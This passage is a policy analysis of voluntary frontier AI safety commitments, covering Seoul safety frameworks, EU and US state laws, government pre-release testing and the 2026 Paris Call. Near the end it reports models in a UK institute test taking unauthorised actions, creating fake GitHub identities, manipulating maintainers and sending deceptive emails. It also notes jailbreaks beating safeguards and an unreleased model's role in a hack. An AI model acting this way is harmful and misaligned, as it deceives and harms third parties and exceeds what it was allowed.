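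The signatories were more international than those of Biden's text. They included Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. All seven companies that had signed Biden's text in July 2023 also signed the Seoul text, as did xAI, which had never publicly joined Biden's. Nvidia, Magic (an American start-up), and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. The UK government's web page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added new names on 7 February 2025.

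### What the companies promised

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the commitments as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each framework has to explain how the company will assess its models, what risk thresholds it would consider intolerable, how it will keep risks below them, and what it will do if it cannot. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

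Suppose a company decides that it could not tolerate a model that enables a novice to make a dangerous virus. It then has to test each frontier model for this ability before release. If a model crosses the threshold, the company can add filters and test again. If neither filters nor other measures work, the company has promised not to release the model. If the model would be dangerous even unreleased, for instance because someone might steal it, the company has promised to stop developing it.

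This is a stronger promise than any in the White House text, and it makes no exception for when rivals are careless. But each company sets its own thresholds, and one that sets them high enough will never have to stop. Companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the result. They can change their approach if they explain why in public. The text names no one to check compliance and contains no penalties.

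The companies also affirmed all eight of the White House promises, from red-teaming to using AI on the world's greatest challenges. Ten of the 20 signatories had already made these promises to Biden, though they were new for xAI. It is debatable whether the Seoul text could settle a forecasting question about labs coordinating on safety, because no company's duties under it depend on what another company does.

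### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the first 16 signatories nine days after the deadline. It judged that six had fulfilled every part of the promise and ten had not, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six companies got an F. The best grade was Anthropic's B-, and the group found vague thresholds even in the policies of companies that had published on time, such as OpenAI and Microsoft. The grades reflect the group's opinion of the policies' quality as well as which companies published them.

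METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, applies the simpler test of whether a suitable document exists. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one.

| Status in late 2025 | First 16 signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | – |
| Published after the Seoul summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
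| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published nothing suitable | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Two of the twelve, xAI and Nvidia, were late. In an early 2025 version of the index, METR listed xAI's framework as a draft and Nvidia among the companies that had yet to publish. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had written a framework for on-device AI, but neither document is a framework for severe risks. Some of the companies that published nothing may have had no model near the frontier and felt they had little to write about, but the promise to publish has no exception for them.

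Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the latest check, graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework, 16 months after the deadline. It covered only some of the signatories, so the count of 12 out of 20 remains the most recent for the whole group. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral responded to its failing grade by saying that the institute's approach penalised open models like its own, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. The Seoul text has no exception for open models. Assessing a model before release arguably matters more when the developer gives away the weights, because it cannot take them back.

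### How far the frameworks kept the promise

The Seoul signatories promised to publish thresholds and a commitment to stop both deployment and development if nothing else works. In December 2025, METR compared the twelve frameworks and found thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all three, and Cohere's had none. On a strict reading, then, six of the 20 signatories had published what they promised, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

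*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. They do not measure compliance with the Seoul text, which was much less demanding.

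One of the findings does bear on the Seoul text's promise that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without making them measurable. An outsider could not tell whether such a company had breached its own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying its peers' best practice on every criterion.

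Some frameworks contained escape clauses that the Seoul text lacks. In early 2025 Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally by mid-2026, and some had made them depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, as Axios pointed out, but the published policies of Anthropic and OpenAI support its account of those two. The Seoul text lets companies change their "approaches" to meeting the commitments if they give reasons, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in 2026. But it is hard to read that as permission to drop the commitments themselves.

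### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a breach concerns openness about testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report on 25 March 2025, saying the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. But TIME reported that Google had offered the model to all its free users within days of launch.

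PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, records what followed. On 9 April Google declined to tell a reporter whether the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had been involved. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, it published a short model card, a document describing the model and its tests. On 28 April it added details of specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

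In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in PauseAI UK's open *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The letter now has 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for safety reports, and say who tested each model and when.

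Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the UK institute and other outside testers rigorously checked its models (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It also told TIME that the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute also received the model, but only after its release.

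Whether Google broke its commitments depends partly on how they were worded. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did, but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so giving the institute the model late is not a clear breach. The politicians had a better case under the paragraph that requires companies to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in testing. Google gave no such explanation for five months, but the paragraph sets no deadline, so Google can argue that it complied in August.

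The letter seems to have had some political force. Google refused to discuss the institute's role when a reporter asked in April, but named testers after the politicians complained. The pressure did not come from the British government, even though it had helped to broker the promise. TIME noted that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but that Britain had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation to align with the Trump administration.

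Other companies also released AI systems without publishing safety reports at the time. OpenAI published the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's first model card. When the letter appeared, xAI had not published a report for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Nolan reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced, so a company can use this argument for any release weaker than the best model available. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

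### How much the Seoul agreement added

Frameworks spread quickly after Seoul, but some of that would have happened anyway. Comparing the frameworks' dates with the summit's puts a rough limit on how much the agreement could have added.

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, so the Seoul agreement cannot have caused either. Google published its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement. Seven of the first 16 signatories published their first frameworks after the summit, and six had not published a suitable one by late 2025. The agreement can therefore have prompted at most seven of the 16 companies (44%) to publish a first framework, or eight (50%) if Google is counted.

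| Group | Published before Seoul | Google | Published after Seoul | Upper bound without Google | Upper bound with Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 16 signatories | 2 | 1 | 7 | 44% | 50% |
| All 20 signatories | 2 | 1 | 9 | 45% | 50% |

The first row is safer because the four companies that joined later may have written a framework, or decided to write one, before joining.

Google's case is hard to classify because governments have to negotiate a text with companies before announcing it, so Google very probably knew that it was about to promise a framework. It may have hurried to finish one so that it would already have met the commitment by the Seoul summit. Or it may have spent months catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI and published when it was ready. Both explanations fit the publication date. Internal drafts from early 2024 would help to decide between them, but Google has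 not released any.

These percentages are upper bounds because some of the seven companies would probably have published without the agreement. They could see what Anthropic and OpenAI had done, and any company selling advanced models in Europe knew that regulation was coming. Meta published its first framework, and Google a revised one, in the week before the Paris summit. This is a good sign that the agreement had some effect, since companies working to their own schedules would have had no particular reason to choose that week. But a deadline can make a company publish a planned document sooner, which is a smaller effect than causing the company to write it.

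The limit applies only to the Seoul agreement, and governments may have had more influence overall. OpenAI's framework came a few weeks after Britain hosted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

Comparing signatories with companies that never signed would help show whether the agreement had an effect, but there are few non-signatories to compare. Among five Chinese developers, signing made no visible difference. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax signed but had not published frameworks by late 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, and the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from either by June 2026.

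Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, made parallel promises, called China's AI Safety Commitments, through an industry alliance in December 2024. METR lists an article by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how closely these mirror the Seoul text. DeepSeek, at least, has not yet published a framework of the kind the Seoul text calls for. Chinese law also requires the companies, for example, to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the authorities. But those rules are mainly about controlling information, not about the catastrophic risks that a Seoul framework is supposed to cover.

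### The European Code of Practice

The frameworks first gained legal weight in Europe. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones. On 10 July 2025 the EU published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that explains how to meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

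Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but they must obey the AI Act either way. Signing the code has legal and practical benefits, whereas the Seoul agreement offered its signatories only a better reputation. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) explains that signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the code, which involves less paperwork and gives them more legal certainty than proving compliance some other way. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) also reported that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

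The commission lists 21 full signatories. Eight had also signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported its decision on 31 July.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Act still applies to Meta, but the company lost the easier way of showing compliance, a real disadvantage that it was evidently willing to accept.

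Mistral, by contrast, signed the code but has not published the framework it promised in Seoul. The two are compatible because the code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models and requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A company could therefore satisfy the regulator without publishing its framework. In that respect, the Seoul promise demands more than the code, though it has no legal force.

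The Act's own duties cannot have come from Seoul, because the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the summit. But the code's drafters were working after several companies had published frameworks, and could draw on them.

### California, New York and Illinois

California went further by making frameworks public and mandatory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports, and described it as a blueprint for other states. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act that December. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

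The three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and in California and Illinois, developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. Only a handful of models exceeded the threshold in July 2026, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The laws apply to any such model that people in the state can use, wherever its developer is based. They can therefore cover companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments and leave out smaller companies that did.

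The duty to set thresholds shows how the wording changed on its way into law.

| Text | What a company must do about thresholds | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Set "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be intolerable without adequate safeguards | Bad publicity |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Define risk levels that "are measurable", including at least one that the model has not reached | Loss of the easier route to showing compliance, and possible action under the Act |
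| California SB 53, 2025 | Publish and follow a framework that describes thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | The same as California, from January 2028 | Action by the state attorney general |

The European version is the most precise because it requires measurable thresholds. California's and Illinois's are closer to Seoul's in letting the company choose its thresholds, but they leave out the most important part of the Seoul commitments, the promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company crossed a threshold and could not reduce the risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model, but the framework provisions do not require a particular decision.

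A company can still give the missing promise legal force by writing it into its framework, since California and Illinois require large developers to comply with what they publish. But the company can then be punished for breaking that promise, which gives it a reason to promise less. It can also remove a promise later. Illinois requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, which is similar to the Seoul rule that companies must explain changes in public.

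It is also hard to tell whether a company is following its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Vague wording makes a violation harder to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show that a company had breached a promise to act "as appropriate".

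Illinois addressed the gap by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, may not have a financial interest in the developer, and must report any material deviation from the law's requirements. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), New York's version required only a single audit, when a developer became large enough for the law to cover it. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors in Illinois would have to make very subjective judgements, which is a fair worry as long as the frameworks they audit are so loosely worded.

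The laws have already changed what at least one company publishes. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill in May 2026, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of all three states, Mondaq reported. OpenAI had endorsed the bill, and Anthropic also supported it. Both already had frameworks, so they had less to do to comply than a rival without one would.

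### Whether lawmakers credit the pledge

California's lawmakers acknowledge voluntary promises but are less clear about which ones they mean. In the bill's opening findings (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), the legislature credits major developers with having "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks as an industry best practice, but adds that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This resembles the pattern in METR's index, where most signatories had published something but the contents varied widely.

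Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, was more direct. A press release on his California Senate website says that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", referring to promises by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models and establish safety protocols. Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, described it in nearly the same way. Neither passage names Seoul, and all four companies had also signed the White House commitments. But the Seoul text is the better match, because only it required a published framework, which is the centre of the California law.

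Wiener had the idea before the Seoul summit, however. In February 2024, three months earlier, he introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety protocols. Newsom vetoed it and set up an expert group to recommend a new approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). SB 53 grew out of that group's work.

The connection with Illinois is more distant. Its legislators borrowed many of the core duties from California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill has no findings section where legislators might have credited a source. At the signing, its supporters talked about past attacks and Congress's failure to act.

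The Seoul summit most plausibly contributed to these laws by making safety frameworks common. When it opened, three companies had one, too few for California to credibly call frameworks an industry practice. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, most of the large American developers had published theirs, which made it hard for them to argue that the law demanded something impossible.

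## Governments as parties: testing agreements and the Paris Call

A government that joins an agreement can break it just as a company can, unlike the governments that only brokered the White House and Seoul commitments. Governments have mostly joined by offering to test models before release. In November 2026, six of them also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a joint declaration with ten companies.

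### Testing after Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration was the best-known result of the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. In it, 28 countries and the European Union promised to cooperate on identifying AI risks and developing policies for them, as Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported. No company was a party to it.

On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, reached a separate understanding with leading labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The governments would build the capacity to test the next generation of models for risks to national security and society, and the labs would work with them on tests before and after release. Britain had announced a testing institute a week earlier, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American one at the summit.

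A statement by the British chair recorded the understanding, which was not a contract. It did not settle how long before release a lab should hand over a model, or what should happen if the tests went badly. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading lab to have given the British institute anything close to access before release. Anthropic had launched new models the month before without the institute testing them first, though the two were discussing how such tests might work. Some of the labs, most of which are American, feared that other countries would demand whatever the labs gave Britain.

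The US institute made written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. They cover major new models before and after release, and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Within months, the American and British institutes had jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They looked mainly at biology, hacking and software development, and published a report on each model. In the Sonnet tests, known jailbreaks usually got past the model's built-in safeguards. The institutes could tell Anthropic about this, but they had no power to stop the release.

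Under such an agreement, the lab gives up some secrecy and some of its engineers' time in return for free testing by specialists, some of whom may know things about weapons that the law forbids a private company to know. The government learns what a model can do before the public, criminals and other states have it. Britain later signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though these also cover areas other than safety, such as research and public services. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) mentions the Cohere memorandum as part of a wider deal between Britain and Canada.

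Access remained patchy even so, as Google's late handover of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British institute showed.

In 2025 the American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one the AI Security Institute. Shamir and Khullar saw the new names as part of a general shift from safety towards innovation and competition between countries. But the testing continued, and in May 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also disclosed that it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, most of them unpublished.

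Like the 2023 White House pledges, the testing agreements outlasted the president under whom the institute signed them. They held up better than the pledges because there was still an office with staff to carry them out, and there were new models to examine.

### The voluntary review of June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of the most powerful models before release. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the resulting framework, which the administration does not plan to publish. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) pieced together the framework's main terms from the order, press reports and people familiar with the process.

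A developer may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly want a version as close to launch-ready as possible. They will keep it in a high-security environment and log access in detail. The developer's employees would apparently have limited access to it during that time. If so, the review would also restrict internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier regulatory proposals ignored. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the hacking of Hugging Face that summer.

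Asking for a nearly finished model makes the tests more realistic, because officials examine almost exactly what the public will get. But if they find a serious problem in the fourth week, the company will have to choose between a hurried repair and a missed launch.

The public doesn't know which models the framework covers. It reportedly applies to closed models (those whose developers don't release the weights) that are "state-of-the-art" and present a risk to national security. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, and the tests used to decide may be classified. The government also has an undisclosed list of "trusted partners" that get early access to the most powerful models.

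Smaller labs and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, complained about the framework. Officials presented it to only a handful of companies, and the smaller labs worry that large ones are shaping the rules in private. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. Some developers don't know whether they could submit one, and they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

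Others told Nolan that the omission could help companies trying to catch up by leaving them fewer obstacles. Both effects are possible, though the fear of an official stamp of approval is more convincing if customers find out which models the government has reviewed, and they may not if everything stays secret. The omission is also odd for national security because the framework would not cover the open-weight models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

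People with differing views on regulation criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only tech companies can read it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian control, argued that it should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The government has good reasons to hide test questions about hacking or weapons, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It is much harder to see why it should hide the definition of a covered model or the length of the review.

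It is also debatable how voluntary the review is. In June 2026 Anthropic had to take its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a government directive, as SecurityWeek reported. The company did not think the government's security concern justified this. A lab that declines the review is refusing a government that recently forced a competitor's products off the market. This may well persuade labs to take part, but it could also make them wary of what they show the reviewers.

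### Whether separate agreements coordinate the labs

If five labs each sign a testing agreement with the same agency, they have made similar promises, but they have coordinated only if some of them act differently because the others signed. The number of signatures therefore does not show whether the labs coordinated.

Suppose that testing takes staff time a lab values at 1 and brings free expertise and goodwill it values at 1.5. The lab gains 0.5 by signing, whether or not its rival signs. If both labs sign, each has made the same sensible decision without influencing the other.

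Now suppose that the test also delays the release by 30 days. The total cost is still 1 if the rival waits too, because neither loses customers to the other, but it is 3 if the rival launches at once. The lab now gains 0.5 when both wait and loses 1.5 when it waits alone. If p is the probability that the rival waits, the lab should agree only if 0.5p − 1.5(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.75. The rival's agreement could therefore persuade the lab to sign, and a government that obtained both agreements would have brought about real coordination.

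The 2024 agreements look more like the first case. The government announced no fixed waiting period, and the labs had their own reasons to want the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic signed at about the same time, but this is weak evidence that either was waiting for the other, since the institute was negotiating with both. Keeping such agreements separate makes them safer under antitrust law, but it also makes it harder to show that they are coordination.

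The August 2026 framework is closer to the second case. Several rivals agreed to it together, and 30 days is a long time for labs that are rarely more than a few months apart. But each lab may still decide whether to submit a model, and the government does not publish a list of the models it receives, so a lab that waits cannot be sure its rival is waiting too. Officials could fix much of this by announcing which models they had reviewed and for how long, without revealing any results. Unless they do so, or tell the labs privately, the framework does little to raise p. How to count such agreements depends on what a forecaster or researcher wants to measure.

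### What the Paris Call requires

French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting followed up on talks at the G7 summit in Évian that June, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. It ended with the Paris Call, whose full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

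| Subject | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Help build a common framework; support independent tests "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Help build a common framework |
| Published results | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format | Publish non-sensitive test findings in the same format |
| Shutdown | Have ways to stop models within their control, including during training and internal use | – |
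| Incidents | Share information about serious incidents and consider a new mechanism for doing so | The same |
| Whistleblowers | Recognise the need for reporting lines that protect their own researchers | Offer secure and confidential channels |
| Liability | – | Recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage |

The common framework would include technical standards and testing methods for dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model. The signatories also agreed to create a public repository, which could hold test results, red-teaming protocols and testing tools, but they did not settle who decides which findings are too sensitive to publish. If carried out, these plans would make it easier to compare models. At present, if one lab reports that its model scored 40% on its own test of hacking ability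 and a rival reports 60% on a different test, outsiders cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

The developers' firmest new promise is probably the one on shutdown mechanisms, which they flatly "commit" to having. None of the White House commitments required a way to switch off a model, let alone one still in training. But the Call does not specify when a company has to use the mechanism, so a company could build one, leave a dangerous model running and still keep the promise. The phrase "within their control" also excludes copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. The developers acknowledged a related danger, abliteration, in which someone edits an open model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they promised nothing specific about it.

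The promise to support independent testing is weaker, because developers will do so only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already admits outside testers can carry on as before, and one that does not can argue that its model poses too little risk to warrant testing.

Elsewhere in the Call, all the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and credible independent evaluation. Taken alone, this would be the most demanding commitment in the Call, but its effect depends on which standards exist and which country's authorities count. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, did not sign.

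The only firm promise that applies to governments alone is to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. In the text, governments only "recognize the need" to clarify liability, although ABC Color reported this as a commitment. EU law already requires France, Finland and the Netherlands to provide channels for reporting many kinds of wrongdoing, so the promise may add little there. It is also unclear how much a Canadian or Norwegian channel would protect an engineer in San Francisco, because protection from an American employer depends mainly on American law.

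The signatories were also cautious about incidents. They made a general commitment to information sharing and early warning, but in the detailed passage they only recognised "the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. A rapid alert system might have helped one signatory, OpenAI, recognise its part in July's attack sooner, if another signatory, Hugging Face, had used it to send other labs the details.

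### Who signed

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, including SaferAI and LawZero, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio leads.

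The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The German news agency dpa-AFX noted in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* that the list of participants included no official EU representatives, although the EU makes many of the rules for three of the six states.

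Official copies of the Call list different signatories. The Dutch government's page adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company that did sign. The nine states it lists are France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so someone may have confused attending with signing. Japan, at least, did not sign. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the government did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage, according to El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

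The wording differs too. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the official French publication, lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as areas that urgently need results. Canada's copy leaves out verification. The omission does not change anyone's duties, but it is unfortunate because the agreement's main weakness is that nobody has to check compliance.

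The lack of signatures from Google and Meta weakens the common framework most. If they test their models by other methods, outsiders still cannot compare all the leading models. Publishing unflattering results may also hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more, because customers would see the faults in their models but not in their rivals' models. The missing signatures weaken the shutdown promise much less, since a lab can stop its own model whether or not Google has promised to do the same.

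### The complaint about teeth

According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power. The signatories agreed on no common limits to risk and set no deadlines. Libnanews (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement specified neither a timetable nor penalties. The signatories wrote of the "urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results", but a government that has opened no whistleblower channel by 2030 could still say it was working on one.

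Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, had no objection to the contents. But he told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that such agreements would never work without regulators to follow them up, "because it hasn't worked before". This is somewhat too pessimistic, since the Seoul commitments had no regulator either and probably led some companies to publish safety frameworks sooner. Seoul did, however, set a deadline, so outsiders could count the companies that missed it.

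The signatories argue that the Call provides a basis for further work. They wrote that they wanted to build on existing frameworks and speed up work already under way, and the text stays open to new signatories. Macron said that the meeting had obtained commitments on independent evaluation, alerts about serious incidents and developers' responsibility. ABC Color reported that his office described the Call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That claim is hard to accept because companies from several continents had already made commitments in a common text at Seoul. The Call is more unusual in having companies and governments sign the same declaration and both take on duties. LawZero and SaferAI also supported it, which suggests that some people who worry a great deal about AI risk thought the text worth having.

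Some of the same governments had called for stricter testing seven weeks earlier. On 22 September Singapore's prime minister joined 21 other leaders in backing a statement initiated by the leaders of Norway and Finland. It called on companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, as CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reported. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations* named Canada, the Netherlands and Bahrain among the signatories. At least five of the six Paris states had therefore supported mandatory testing before they accepted testing "where appropriate".

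This fits the argument that a common text contains only what its least willing signatory accepts. But the comparison is not quite fair to the Paris Call, because the governments in September were asking others to act, which required nothing of the governments themselves, while in Paris ten companies agreed to act, at least in part. A weaker promise from OpenAI may change more than a stronger demand addressed to it, provided that somebody checks whether OpenAI keeps the promise.

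### What a government adds by joining

The clearest benefit of having a government as a party is that its staff can test models. A testing institute can examine the model itself, not only what the lab chose to disclose, and its findings may contradict the company's. This benefit comes much more from the testing agreements than from the Paris Call, which does not oblige any of the six governments to test a particular model. Britain's institute was among the first to test unreleased models, but Britain is missing from Canada's list of signatories. According to Libnanews, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise at the meeting.

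Government testers can also do harm. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards. Nolan reported that the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, and it began to build better network controls and real-time monitoring.

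A lab that hands over a model therefore has a reason to want promises in return, such as secure handling, a time limit and a warning if something goes wrong. A government that only brokers an agreement makes no such promises, so it cannot break them. If a party to the agreement lets a model escape or leaks its weights, the lab can complain and withhold its next model, which gives it some leverage where refusing is safe. After June 2026 an American lab might hesitate to refuse its own government, but it could probably refuse the British institute with little risk.

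The Paris governments have fewer duties, and these are vague. The whistleblower channels will be the easiest to check, because a journalist can ask each of the six governments where an employee should send a complaint. It will take longer to judge whether the repository of test results is useful, though it would be easy to see if it were empty.

A testing agreement also creates a continuing relationship, since both sides have work to do on every new model. As in the repeated version of the two-lab game, cheating has later consequences, because a lab that withholds one model can expect more suspicion when it submits the next. Both sides also learn practical details that declarations don't cover, such as how much notice testers need and which safeguards to switch off for testing.

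But a tester that relies on voluntary access may also go easy on a lab to keep that access. The British institute's report on Mythos 5 is some evidence against this worry, since its findings embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic, which supplies the institute with models and can still withhold the next one.

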